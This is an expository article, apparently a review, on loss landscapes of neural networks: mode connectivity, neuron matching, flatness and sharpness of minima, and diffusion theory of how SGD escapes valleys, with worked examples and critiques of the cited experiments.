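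Kuditipudi and colleagues also show that a related property, noise stability, is enough to guarantee a low-loss path. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that the solutions SGD finds become more dropout stable as networks widen, so the barriers between them vanish. Of these explanations for the paths found in practice, I would give dropout stability the most weight, because anyone can measure it in a trained network.

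### Networks wider than their training set

The strongest theorem allows no rise in loss at all. It concerns the set of all weights whose training loss is at or below some level, which mathematicians call a sublevel set. Such a set is connected if a path inside it joins any two of its points. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that every sublevel set is connected under these conditions:

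- the network is fully connected, with any number of layers;
- the loss is convex, and no two training examples are identical;
- the first hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are training examples, and each later layer is narrower than the one before;
- the neurons use a strictly increasing function made of straight pieces, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs without cutting them off.

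For ordinary ReLU, every hidden layer has to be that wide. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) later reduced the required width of the first layer from 2N neurons to N + 1, where N is the number of training examples. This leaves little room for improvement, because with only N neurons the sublevel set can be disconnected.

Such a wide layer lets the network produce any outputs on the training examples. Both networks can therefore switch to the same later layers without changing their outputs, and then move in a straight line towards the same better outputs.

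CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even the improved theorem requires a first layer of 50,001 neurons. It also doesn't cover convolutional networks, as Nguyen acknowledges. A connected set doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss either, since gradient descent can still stall at a saddle point or fail from a bad starting point.

### Matching neurons

The order of the neurons also helps explain why loss rises along straight lines between minima. A hidden layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which give the same function. Nothing makes two training runs settle on the same ordering, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons. In the two-neuron XOR network, averaging the two orderings gives an output of −0.5 where it should be 1.

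In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for a wide enough network, the neurons of most SGD solutions can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains on the straight line between any two of those solutions.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) developed ways to find such orders. One pairs neurons with similar weights, and another pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same data. Both reorder a layer by moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, so the network's function stays the same. After matching, they found no barrier along the straight line between independently trained ResNets. They also built a counterexample in which no ordering removes the barrier, and concluded that linear connectivity comes from the training procedure rather than the network's architecture.

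Later work has both supported and qualified the conjecture. According to Baturin's review, Ferbach and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide networks trained by SGD become linearly connected after matching. Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that some of the remaining barrier comes from the averaging itself. If two matched neurons have signals of equal variance with correlation ρ, the average of the signals has only (1 + ρ)/2 of that variance. This reduction in variance builds up through the layers until neurons deep in the averaged network give almost the same output for every image. Jordan and colleagues rescale the signals to correct this, which is useful for combining networks. But rescaling changes the network at the midpoint, so a low loss afterwards does not show that the loss was low along the original straight line.

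*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak claim, that a suitable neuron ordering exists for each pair of networks, from a strong one, that each network has a single ordering that works with all the others. Most of the evidence concerns pairs. Crisostomi points out that pairwise matching isn't guaranteed to be consistent, because matching network P to Q, Q to R and R back to P may leave the neurons in a different order from the one they started in. Crisostomi's method matches all the networks at once and improves accuracy by up to 20% when merging five models.

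*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) applies the conjecture to a single network and its mirror image. If every filter in an image classifier is flipped left to right, the new network treats mirrored pictures as the old one treated the originals. When mirrored pictures are equally common in the data, the flipped network is an equally good solution. Under the conjecture, a straight low-loss path should then connect the two networks after matching. The paper conjectures from this that most trained networks are close to a design with mirror symmetry built into every layer.

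### Same loss, different reasons

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether paths can join networks that solve the same task in different ways. They added a three-by-three-pixel box to each CIFAR-10 picture, at a position that indicated the correct class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the position of the box. Another, trained on pictures without boxes, had to recognise the objects. Both do well on pictures with a correctly placed box, so both are minima for that data.

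Curved paths with one adjustable control point joined the two networks easily, but straight lines did not, even after neuron matching. When the researchers moved the boxes to random positions, the accuracy of the box-reading network collapsed, while the other network's accuracy stayed the same. So the network must stop relying on the box somewhere along the curved path, and this change can't be detected from the loss on the original pictures.

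Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two minima, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, then the networks must use different features of the data. They prove this for a simplified case with one hidden layer and support it with experiments in larger networks. Networks that use different features can sometimes still have a straight low-loss line between them. The conjecture is also hard to apply to a particular pair of networks, because nobody can check every ordering of the neurons in a large layer. A failed search for a straight line may only mean that the neurons were poorly matched.

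They also tried to retrain networks that relied on the box. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained first on data in which 60% of the pictures had boxes, then on 2,500 pictures without any. In the last column, the box is in the right place for its class but the picture shows something else, so a high score means the network still relies on the box.

| Retraining method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, wrong picture |
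|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

On pictures without boxes, all three networks perform about equally well, but ordinary retraining left the reliance on the box almost intact. The connectivity-based method removed it by creating a barrier on the straight line back to the old network and encouraging the new one to represent pictures with and without boxes in the same way. This doesn't prove that the barrier alone changed the behaviour, and both parts of the method mattered in the researchers' tests.

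Networks can differ in similar ways without an artificial shortcut like the box or the different training data used in the first experiment. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja et al., 2022) compared text classifiers that had all started from the same pretrained language model. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. A classifier can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the sentences share the same words, but that fails on a pair such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The HANS test set consists of pairs designed to expose such shortcuts.

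Juneja and colleagues grouped the classifiers by how far the loss rose on the straight lines between them, using only ordinary examples, and found two clusters. Classifiers in the larger cluster tended to take sentence structure into account, while those in the smaller one treated sentences as unordered collections of words. Cluster membership predicted the HANS scores significantly better than the sharpness of the minima did. The same pattern appeared in a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The clusters are separate only along straight lines, so a curved low-loss path may still connect them, as one did between the networks that Lubana and colleagues trained.

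### From memorising to generalising

A single training run can produce both kinds of behaviour, a phenomenon called grokking. The network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then starts getting the new ones right after much more training. Tian and colleagues studied this in the small transformers that add two numbers modulo 97, training the network on a random half of the 9,409 possible sums.

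One explanation of grokking involves two low-loss regions that partly overlap, one for the half of the data used in training and one for the other half. In this account, training first brings the weights into the part where only the training loss is low, and later into the overlap. After the network gets every training example right, the weights keep moving because the cross-entropy is still above zero and still has a gradient. They drift within the region of low training loss, although that loss occasionally spikes along the way.

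To test the idea, Tian and colleagues kept the network, its settings and the size of the training set the same and changed only how they divided the sums. They kept each sum in the same half as its mirror image, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 were either both in the training set or both outside it. Across ten random seeds, accuracy on the unseen half remained low. When they relaxed the rule so that only about 70% of the mirrored pairs stayed together, grokking gradually returned.

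The experiment shows convincingly that the choice of training examples can decide whether grokking happens, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that misaligned regions are the cause. Tian and colleagues could not measure the regions directly, and the result has a simpler possible explanation. Under a random split, about half of the unseen sums appear in the training set with their numbers in reverse order, so the network can answer them by learning that order doesn't matter. Keeping each pair together prevents this. Under either explanation, a network with low training loss can get nearly all new sums right or most of them wrong.

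### What a shared path leaves open

A low-loss path guarantees only that the networks along it fit the data used to compute the loss. They may still respond differently to inputs that data does not cover, such as a picture with its box in the wrong place. A straight low-loss line is somewhat better evidence, though not proof, that two networks work alike.

Nguyen's theorem implies that, in a network wide enough to meet its conditions, all the minima with the lowest possible loss lie in one connected region, including any that generalise badly. SGD can end at a bad minimum, as the experiment with randomly labelled pictures showed. A low-loss path between that minimum and a good one would not make them generalise equally well, so it would still matter where in the region SGD stops.

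## Flat along a path and flat across it

How freely SGD can move through a connected region of low loss depends on how flat the region is. Researchers use the word "flat" for at least four different things:

- The loss is constant along a path.
- The curvature in the direction of the path is zero.
- The curvature across the path is low, so the loss rises slowly when the weights step off it sideways.
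- The network's function stays the same along the path, because changes to some weights cancel changes to others.

The loss can stay flat along a path between two minima and still rise steeply across it, just as a level road can run along the bottom of a gorge with steep walls.

### Curves of exact minima

Suppose θ(t) traces a curve on which every point is an exact minimum. The gradient is then zero all along it:

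∇L(θ(t)) = 0 for every t

Differentiating with respect to t gives:

H(θ(t)) θ′(t) = 0

Here H is the Hessian and θ′(t) is the tangent to the curve. The equation means that the tangent is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. It doesn't limit the other eigenvalues, so the curvature across the curve can be zero or any positive value.

Constant loss along a path does not guarantee zero curvature in the path's direction. On the bowl L = ½(x² + y²), the loss is ½ everywhere on the circle of radius 1, but the gradient there is not zero and the curvature is 1 in every direction, including along the circle. AutoNEB should largely avoid this problem because it keeps moving the pivots until little slope remains perpendicular to the path.

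Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use a landscape that separates the two directions completely:

L(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

Every point on the line x = 0 is a minimum. The curvature along the line is zero and the curvature across it is g(y), which can be any positive function. If g(y) is always 100, this is the straight trough described earlier. If g(y) varies, the trough is narrower in some places and wider in others, but its floor stays level.

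### A network with two weights

The same thing happens in a very small neural network. The first weight multiplies the input by u, the second multiplies the result by v, and the network should output 1 when the input is 1. Half the squared error is:

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

The minima form the curve uv = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The loss is zero everywhere on each branch, but any path between the branches must pass through u = 0 or v = 0, where the loss is ½.

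On the curve, the rows of the Hessian are (v², 1) and (1, u²). Multiplying this matrix by (u, −v), the direction of the curve, gives zero. Multiplying it by (v, u), the direction across the curve, gives the same vector times u² + v². The two eigenvalues are therefore 0 along the curve and u² + v² across it.

| Minimum (u, v) | Curvature along | Curvature across | Loss after a sideways step of 0.1 |
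|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.011 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 4.25 | 0.022 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 100.01 | 0.50 |

Adding weights to the chain adds flat directions but doesn't make the steep direction less steep. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that the Hessian of such a chain has only one nonzero eigenvalue at every minimum. For the loss ½(w₁w₂…wₘ − 1)², that eigenvalue is 1/w₁² + … + 1/wₘ². A chain of ten weights has nine flat directions at each minimum, and the curvature in the remaining direction is at least 10, compared with at least 2 for two weights.

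### Flat directions that change the network

Moving along the curve uv = 1 doesn't change what the network does, since its output for any input x is uvx = x. Moving along other flat paths can change the output on inputs outside the training set. One case is a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on a single example where both inputs and the target are 1. Its loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so its minima form the straight line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The curvature across this line is 2 everywhere, but on a new example with inputs 1 and 0, the model outputs 1 at the minimum (1, 0) and 0 at the minimum (0, 1).

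Moving along the path changes the curvature across it but not the function in the first example, and the function but not the curvature in the second. The function must also change along the paths that Draxler and colleagues found, because the networks at the two ends of each path make different mistakes.

Large networks have many flat directions. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) counts them for networks with one output and squared error. If the network has n weights and fits d examples exactly, and the examples impose independent conditions, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the loss is flat in 950,000 directions and rises in 50,000. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe the minima in this situation as a smooth surface with n − d dimensions.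 A lemma in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) states that the directions of zero curvature are exactly those that run along the surface.

Trained networks fit this description only approximately. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) cites measurements in which most eigenvalues were close to zero, some were positive and a few were slightly negative. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards in some direction, so training had not stopped at an exact minimum.

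### Rescaling and the case against sharpness

Doubling u and halving v takes the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). This is the rescaling that leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged, with α = 2. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) worked out how this changes the Hessian when there is one hidden layer. Entries for two first-layer weights are divided by α², entries for two second-layer weights are multiplied by α², and mixed entries stay the same. This turns the Hessian at (1, 1), which has 1 in every position, into the one at (2, 0.5), with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4).

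Unless the Hessian is zero, a suitable α makes its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, Dinh and colleagues could raise many eigenvalues at once. The rescaled network does exactly as well on new data as the original. Every minimum that generalises well therefore has an equally good counterpart that is extremely sharp, so sharpness alone cannot explain why some minima generalise better than others.

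Measures that don't use the Hessian have trouble too. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness by the size of the connected region around the minimum where the error is nearly the same. In the two-weight example, the region where the loss is below some small threshold is a strip around the curve. The strip narrows as it goes out, but it never ends, and its area is infinite. By this measure (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally flat because they lie in the same strip, even though the strip is narrower at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

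Another measure is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can make one layer's weights so small that setting them all to zero stays within that distance, and the resulting network gives the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues found no such flaw in a version of this measure that searches only a random subset of directions. They also acknowledge that the minima that generalised well in earlier experiments tended to be flatter. They argue against flatness as an explanation for generalisation, but the two could still be correlated among the minima that training usually reaches.

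*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* extends the result beyond rescaling to a broad class of symmetries, measuring sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Under mild conditions, following such a symmetry far enough leads to arbitrarily sharp minima.

Even with the weights' scale fixed, "flat across" depends on how one combines the curvatures into a single number. Suppose the nonzero eigenvalues are 10 and 10 at one minimum, and 12 and 1 at another. The first minimum is flatter by the largest eigenvalue and the second by the sum. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found such a conflict in a model that represents one matrix as the product of two. The minima that are flattest by a scaled version of the sum are the balanced ones, where the two factors match each other in a precise sense, but those that are flattest by the largest eigenvalue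 need not be balanced.

Second derivatives can also miss differences in flatness. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, gives the loss y² + x²y⁴, whose minima form the line y = 0. The curvature across the line is 2 at every minimum, but away from the line the loss rises faster when x is far from zero. This difference affects gradient descent, which converges to (0, 0), the flattest point on the line, if its steps shrink slowly enough.

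### Why training still depends on sharpness

Di Carlo and colleagues reply to Dinh and colleagues that the Hessian still governs how SGD moves, even if it is a poor guide to generalisation. Rescaling a network without changing its outputs still changes the next training step, because SGD computes that step from the rescaled weights.

Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, analyses gradient descent on the two-weight network's loss. Close to a minimum, each step multiplies a small sideways error by 1 − η(u² + v²), where η is the learning rate. The minima at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) represent the same network. With η = 0.6, the factor is −0.2 at (1, 1), so the error shrinks quickly. At (2, 0.5) it is −1.55, so the error grows and gradient descent cannot settle there.

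A minimum (u, v) is stable only if u² + v² is at most 2/η. Since u² + v² is at least 2 everywhere on the curve, no minimum is stable once η exceeds 1. Moon proves that for η between 1 and about 1.24, gradient descent from almost every starting point in a certain region ends up alternating between two points.

Dinh and colleagues are right that sharpness depends on the choice of coordinates. A theory of which minimum SGD selects should still include sharpness, measured by the curvature in the coordinates in which SGD runs. Whether the selected network does well on new data is a separate question.

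Symmetry limits the motion in one way. In the two-weight example, the gradient is (uv − 1) times (v, u), which is at right angles to the rescaling direction (u, −v) even away from the minima. The slope of the loss therefore never pushes the weights in that direction, although noise can still move them along the curve indirectly.

### Strictly flat and essentially flat

The curve uv = 1 is strictly flat because the loss is exactly constant along it. The paths between trained image classifiers are only "essentially flat", as Draxler and colleagues put it. Xie and colleagues call these paths "strictly flat" where they set up their theory and "essentially flat" in their later discussion.

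In the abstract of an early version of their paper, Draxler and colleagues wrote that each minimum has at least one "vanishing" Hessian eigenvalue besides those due to symmetries such as rescaling, but in the paper's conclusion they wrote only of "low" eigenvalues. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss rises by 0.0162 from the minima to the peak of the path. If it rose like a parabola over a distance of 25 in weight space (a figure chosen only for illustration), the curvature along the path would be 2 × 0.0162/25², or about 0.00005, which is tiny but not zero.

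Nearly constant loss along a path doesn't even guarantee low curvature along it. If the loss had ripples 0.1 apart and varied by only 0.001 either side of its average, the curvature along the path would reach about 4, nearly as high as the curvature across the curve at (2, 0.5). This is an extreme case, but measurements of the loss at widely spaced points could miss such ripples. Researchers have to measure the curvature itself to know whether it is low.

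Cross-entropy loss reaches zero only if the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which is impossible with finite weights. Without a penalty on large weights, a classifier that gets every training example right can always lower its loss a little by becoming more confident. Its loss therefore has no exact minimum, and the argument about tangents holds only approximately.

### When a small rise matters

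The largest relative rise in training loss in the published results of Draxler and colleagues is eightfold, from 0.0101 at the minima to 0.0808 at the peak, for the smaller of two DenseNets on CIFAR-100. Such ratios exaggerate a rise from a loss near zero, and they also depend on how good the search for a low-loss path was. For the larger DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the peak was 14 times the loss at the minima in an early version of the paper and about five times in the published one.

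The smaller DenseNet's rise of 0.07 is slight compared with an untrained network's loss of 4.6 or the minima's test loss of 1.30. It is negligible for judging whether the networks along the path still fit the training data.

In the theory of Xie and colleagues, noise in a direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction. The weights therefore don't diffuse along a direction with zero curvature, however long training lasts, but they do diffuse slowly along one with low curvature. The spread of the runs grows as √(2Dt), so if D is 10,000 times smaller, the runs take 10,000 times as long to spread equally far. Whether this slow diffusion is negligible depends on the length of training.

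In the same theory, the time SGD needs to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The loss of an untrained network doesn't affect this time. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the exponent a hundred times larger for the same barrier and batch size, so a barrier that hardly slows SGD early in training may stop it later.

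The eightfold ratio is also more informative about gradient noise than about fit. When a classifier is confident, the cross-entropy gradient for an example is roughly proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong classes. On the DenseNet path, that probability typically rises from about 1% at the minima to 8% at the peak. If the outputs are equally sensitive to the weights at both places, each example's gradient is about eight times as large at the peak. Gradient noise could therefore be much stronger in the middle of the path than at its ends, even though the networks fit the training data well along the whole path.

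## How diffusion theory predicts which minimum SGD selects

Xie and colleagues predict which minimum SGD selects by calculating how long noise takes to carry the weights out of the valley around each one. SGD should be most likely to end in the valleys that take longest to leave. The calculation comes from physics, where the same mathematics describes how random collisions eventually push a molecule over an energy barrier.

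### From separate steps to a moving cloud

One step of SGD follows the slope of the loss and adds noise:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ) + η√C(θ) ζ

Here ζ is a vector of independent standard normal random variables, and C(θ) is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the noise in each coordinate, and the other entries are the covariances between coordinates.

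When the learning rate is small, thousands of small steps look like continuous motion. Let time t be η times the number of steps, so that each step lasts a time η. SGD then becomes a stochastic differential equation, which describes motion under random pushes:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2D(θ)) dW, where D(θ) = ηC(θ)/2

The first term is the drift down the slope. In the second term, dW is a random push with variance dt, and the diffusion matrix D sets how strongly it acts in each direction. Over one step, dt equals η, so the second term has variance 2Dη = η²C, the same as the noise in the original update.

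This equation follows a single run. The Fokker–Planck equation follows the whole cloud of possible runs, with P(θ, t) for the density of the cloud at weights θ and time t. For a network with one weight it is:

∂P/∂t = ∂/∂θ [P · dL/dθ] + ∂²/∂θ² [D · P]

The first term moves the cloud downhill and the second spreads it out. With many weights, the first term becomes a sum over the weights and the second a sum over all pairs of weights.

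Li, Tai and E proved in 2017 that the continuous equation approximates SGD when the learning rate is small, as Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo recount in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025). At larger learning rates the approximation can fail. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) identifies combinations of learning rate, curvature and noise for which the continuous equation predicts that the spread of runs stays bounded, while the spread of real SGD runs grows exponentially. Large steps can also cause escapes from sharp minima, which the theory attributes to noise. In a one-weight example in *Stochastic learning flow*, a higher learning rate moves gradient descent from a sharp minimum to a broader one without any minibatch noise.

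The theory also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. In 2019, Simsekli and colleagues argued that it is heavy-tailed, with occasional very large jumps. Xie and colleagues replied that this result came from pooling the noise across all weights, as if every weight had the same noise distribution. When they compared the noise across minibatches, it looked close to a bell curve, at least for batch sizes above 16.

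### Why the noise should follow the curvature

Next, the theory needs the noise covariance C. Near a minimum, Xie and colleagues use

C ≈ H/B, and therefore D ≈ ηH/(2B)

where H is the Hessian and B the batch size. They get there by way of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average over examples of each example's gradient multiplied by itself. Near a minimum the average gradient is almost zero, so the Fisher matrix divided by B is a good approximation to C. In statistics, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian when the loss is the negative log of a probability and the model's probabilities are correct.

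Suppose, for example, that a model with one weight w predicts that a coin will land heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The gradient of its loss is −(1 − p) when the coin lands heads and p when it lands tails, and the curvature is p(1 − p) in both cases. If half the tosses are heads, the best prediction is p = ½. The gradients there are −½ and ½, so their average square is ¼, which equals the curvature.

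Xie and colleagues compared the two matrices entry by entry for a small trained network on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999. On the Avila dataset, the best fit was C = 1.004 H/B. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a curved relation. For example, x and x^1.4 have a correlation of 0.99 when the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Fisher argument gets weaker as a network memorises its training labels. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that each training image has one fixed label, so the model's probabilities match the data only if every correct label gets a probability of 1, which takes infinitely large weights. In the coin model, if every toss is heads and the model gives heads a probability of 0.98, each squared gradient is 0.02² = 0.0004, while the curvature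 is 0.0196, which is 49 times as large.

Noise and curvature are still closely related. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the noise mostly lined up with the eigenvectors of the Hessian. The average correlation between the noise in different eigenvector directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 when they rotated the noise matrix at random. Within a layer, the noise variance in a direction was proportional to the curvature raised to a power γ, which was close to 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. Their explanation is that the Hessian depends on the average of the individual examples' curvatures, while the noise depends on the average of their squares, which gives extra weight to the steepest directions.

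If γ is 1.4, doubling the curvature multiplies the noise variance by 2.6 instead of 2, which would strengthen the predicted preference for flat minima. But these powers describe how noise varies with curvature across directions at a single minimum, and predicting which of two minima SGD selects requires the same relation to hold at both. In the simplified two-valley model of Yang and colleagues, any noise that increased with curvature gave qualitatively the same results.

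### Escape over a saddle

In 1940, the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated how long random knocks take to push a particle out of a valley. The easiest way out is over a saddle, the lowest point on the ridge between two valleys. The slope there is zero, and the loss curves down along the way out and up in every other direction.

Xie and colleagues apply Kramers' method to SGD with three assumptions.

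- **Quadratic approximation.** Near the minimum and near the saddle, the slope and the Hessian are enough to describe the loss.
- **Quasi-equilibrium.** The cloud settles into a steady shape inside the valley long before much of it leaks out. The researchers compare the valleys to calm lakes joined by fast rivers.
- **Low temperature.** The noise is weak compared with the barrier, so escapes are rare. As a rule of thumb, the barrier divided by D should be more than 6.

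With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the last condition holds if the barrier is more than 0.00023 times the curvature. For a curvature of 10, the barrier only has to exceed 0.0023, which is very low. They also assume at first that a single route over a saddle dominates, and they leave out flat paths, where they expect almost no diffusion.

The calculation is easiest to follow with one weight. Let a be the minimum, b the saddle and ΔL the barrier between them.

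1. Inside the valley, drift inwards balances diffusion outwards. The density of the cloud falls off as exp(−(L(θ) − L(a))/Dₐ), where Dₐ is the noise strength at the minimum. Adding up this density gives the total probability of being in the valley.
2. Few runs get as high as the saddle, so the flow over it is tiny. It is proportional to exp(−sΔL/Dₐ − (1 − s)ΔL/D_b), where D_b is the noise strength at the saddle. The number s, between 0 and 1, is the share of the climb on which the noise has its valley strength.
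3. Dividing the probability in the valley by the flow out of it gives the mean escape time.

The second step has a problem. The curvature is positive at the minimum and negative at the saddle, so it must be zero somewhere between them. If the noise were proportional to the size of the curvature everywhere, it would vanish at that point, and in a model with a single weight, SGD could never get past it. Real minibatch noise doesn't vanish there, because the examples' gradients still differ. The proportionality must therefore fail somewhere between the minimum and the saddle, and s represents how the noise actually behaves there.

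Barbieri and colleagues avoid this assumption by working with the true noise matrix, but their results are much looser. They prove that the time to leave a ball around a minimum grows at least in proportion to B/η and at most exponentially in B/η. The upper bound requires some noise in one fixed direction at every point of the region.

### The two escape times

For comparison, Xie and colleagues first give the escape time for gradient descent with added white noise, which has the same strength D everywhere and in every direction:

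τ = (2π/|H_be|) · √(−det H_b / det Hₐ) · exp(ΔL/D)

Their result for SGD is:

τ = (2π/|H_be|) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/Hₐₑ + (1 − s)/|H_be|)]

The symbols are:

- τ, the mean escape time, in units of the learning rate times the number of steps;
- Hₐ and H_b, the Hessians at the minimum and the saddle, with det for the product of the eigenvalues;
- Hₐₑ and H_be, the curvatures at the minimum and the saddle in the escape direction e;
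- ΔL, the height of the barrier;
- s, the share of the climb with valley-strength noise;
- η and B, the learning rate and batch size.

With white noise, the sharpness of the valley affects only the determinant in front of the exponential. With SGD, the curvature in the escape direction appears inside the exponential, because sharper valleys have stronger noise. The claim that SGD exponentially favors flat minima is based on this difference.

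The SGD formula no longer contains the determinants. Near a minimum, the cloud's variance in any direction is D divided by the curvature. For SGD, D is ηH/(2B), so the curvature cancels and the variance is η/(2B) in every direction. SGD therefore stays no longer in a valley that is wide perpendicular to the escape path than in a narrow one with the same barrier and the same curvature along that path.

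### A worked example

Take a batch size of 100, a learning rate of 0.1, a barrier of 0.1, s = ½ and a saddle curvature of 10. The factor 2BΔL/η is then 200. For a valley whose curvature in the escape direction is 10, the exponent is:

200 × (0.5/10 + 0.5/10) = 20

For a valley with curvature 20, it is:

200 × (0.5/20 + 0.5/10) = 15

The factor in front of the exponential is the same for both valleys, so SGD stays in the flatter one e⁵ (about 148) times as long. It takes about 3 billion training steps to escape the flatter valley and about 20 million to escape the sharper one. With white noise, doubling the curvature in the escape direction would change the escape time by a factor of only √2 (about 1.4).

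The factor of 148 depends heavily on the inputs:

| Case | Exponent, flatter valley | Exponent, sharper valley | Ratio of escape times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 15 | 148 |
| s = 0.1 | 20 | 19 | 2.7 |
| s = 0.9 | 20 | 11 | 8,100 |
| Batch size 200 | 40 | 30 | 22,000 |
| Sharper valley's barrier a third higher | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The theory gives no general value for s, but changing s alone moves the ratio from 2.7 to 8,100. A modest difference in barrier height can also cancel the effect of curvature.

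The example also shows where the continuous equation stops being reliable. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 20 is exactly at the limit where plain gradient descent becomes unstable, so real SGD could leave the sharper valley quickly even without the escape mechanism the theory describes. A batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01 give the same two exponents and keep the curvature well below the stability limit.

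### From escape times to probabilities

Suppose two valleys are joined by one saddle and training runs for a very long time. The cloud stops changing when as many runs cross in one direction as in the other, which happens when the probability of each valley is proportional to its escape time:

P(valley a) = τₐ / (τₐ + τ_b)

In the worked example, SGD would be in the flatter valley 99.3% of the time.

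If several saddles lead out of a valley, their escape rates add up, so two identical exits halve the escape time. With three or more valleys, escape times alone can give the wrong long-run probabilities. For example, suppose three valleys lie in a row, with equal rates of crossing in both directions at each saddle. Balancing the flow across each saddle separately gives the correct long-run probability of a third for each valley. Escape times alone would suggest 40%, 20% and 40%, because the middle valley has two exits and half the escape time of the others, but this ignores the runs that enter the middle valley from both sides.

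Under this rule, doubling the batch size in the example raises the flatter valley's advantage from 148 to 22,000, but in practice small batches usually lead to flat minima. Yang and colleagues find the same pattern in their two-valley model, where stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley at any fixed stage of training. Xie and colleagues argue that large-batch training escapes valleys too slowly to reach many of them. Both explanations depend on whether training lasts long enough for these probabilities to apply.

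### What the escape experiments measured

Xie and colleagues first tested the formula on the Styblinski–Tang function, a standard test function with known minima and saddles. They started SGD at a minimum of the ten-dimensional version and counted the steps until it crossed the valley's boundary. The logarithm of the escape time followed the predicted straight lines, with correlations above 0.99.

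They then turned to real data, using fully connected networks with ten hidden neurons on four tabular datasets:

- Avila, which identifies the scribes of a medieval Bible;
- Banknote Authentication;
- Cardiotocography, which consists of fetal heart recordings;
- Sensorless Drive Diagnosis, which concerns faults in electric motors.

They trained each network for 200 to 1,000 epochs to bring it close to a minimum, then measured 100 escapes at each setting. The formula predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is linear in the batch size, 1/η and 1/k, where k is the factor by which they scaled the curvature. All three predictions held on all four datasets.

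In these networks, however, Xie and colleagues counted a run as having escaped once any weight had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value. They say they don't know which valleys lie within that range. A run could leave the range without crossing a saddle, for example by drifting along a nearly flat direction.

Two of the straight lines, those for batch size B and inverse learning rate 1/η, would appear even in a quadratic bowl with no saddle. At a distance r from the bottom of a bowl with curvature H, the loss has risen by ½Hr². Dividing this by the noise strength D = ηH/(2B) gives Br²/η, so when the noise is weak, the logarithm of the time to reach the edge of the box is linear in B and in 1/η. The results are therefore good evidence that Hessian-shaped noise controls how fast SGD leaves a neighbourhood, but weak evidence about crossings between minima.

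A separate problem is that the sharpness test repeats the learning-rate test. To make a minimum k times sharper, the researchers multiplied every weight by √k inside the loss function and shrank the box to match. SGD on this rescaled loss takes the same course, step for step, as SGD on the original loss with a learning rate of kη. The claim about flat minima concerns different minima of one network, which this test doesn't compare.

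The main sharpness and learning-rate tests on the four datasets also used a batch size of 1, well below the size at which the researchers had found that the noise roughly follows a bell curve. They take the good fit as a sign that the formula works beyond its assumptions, but it may instead mean that straight-line fits are easy to obtain.

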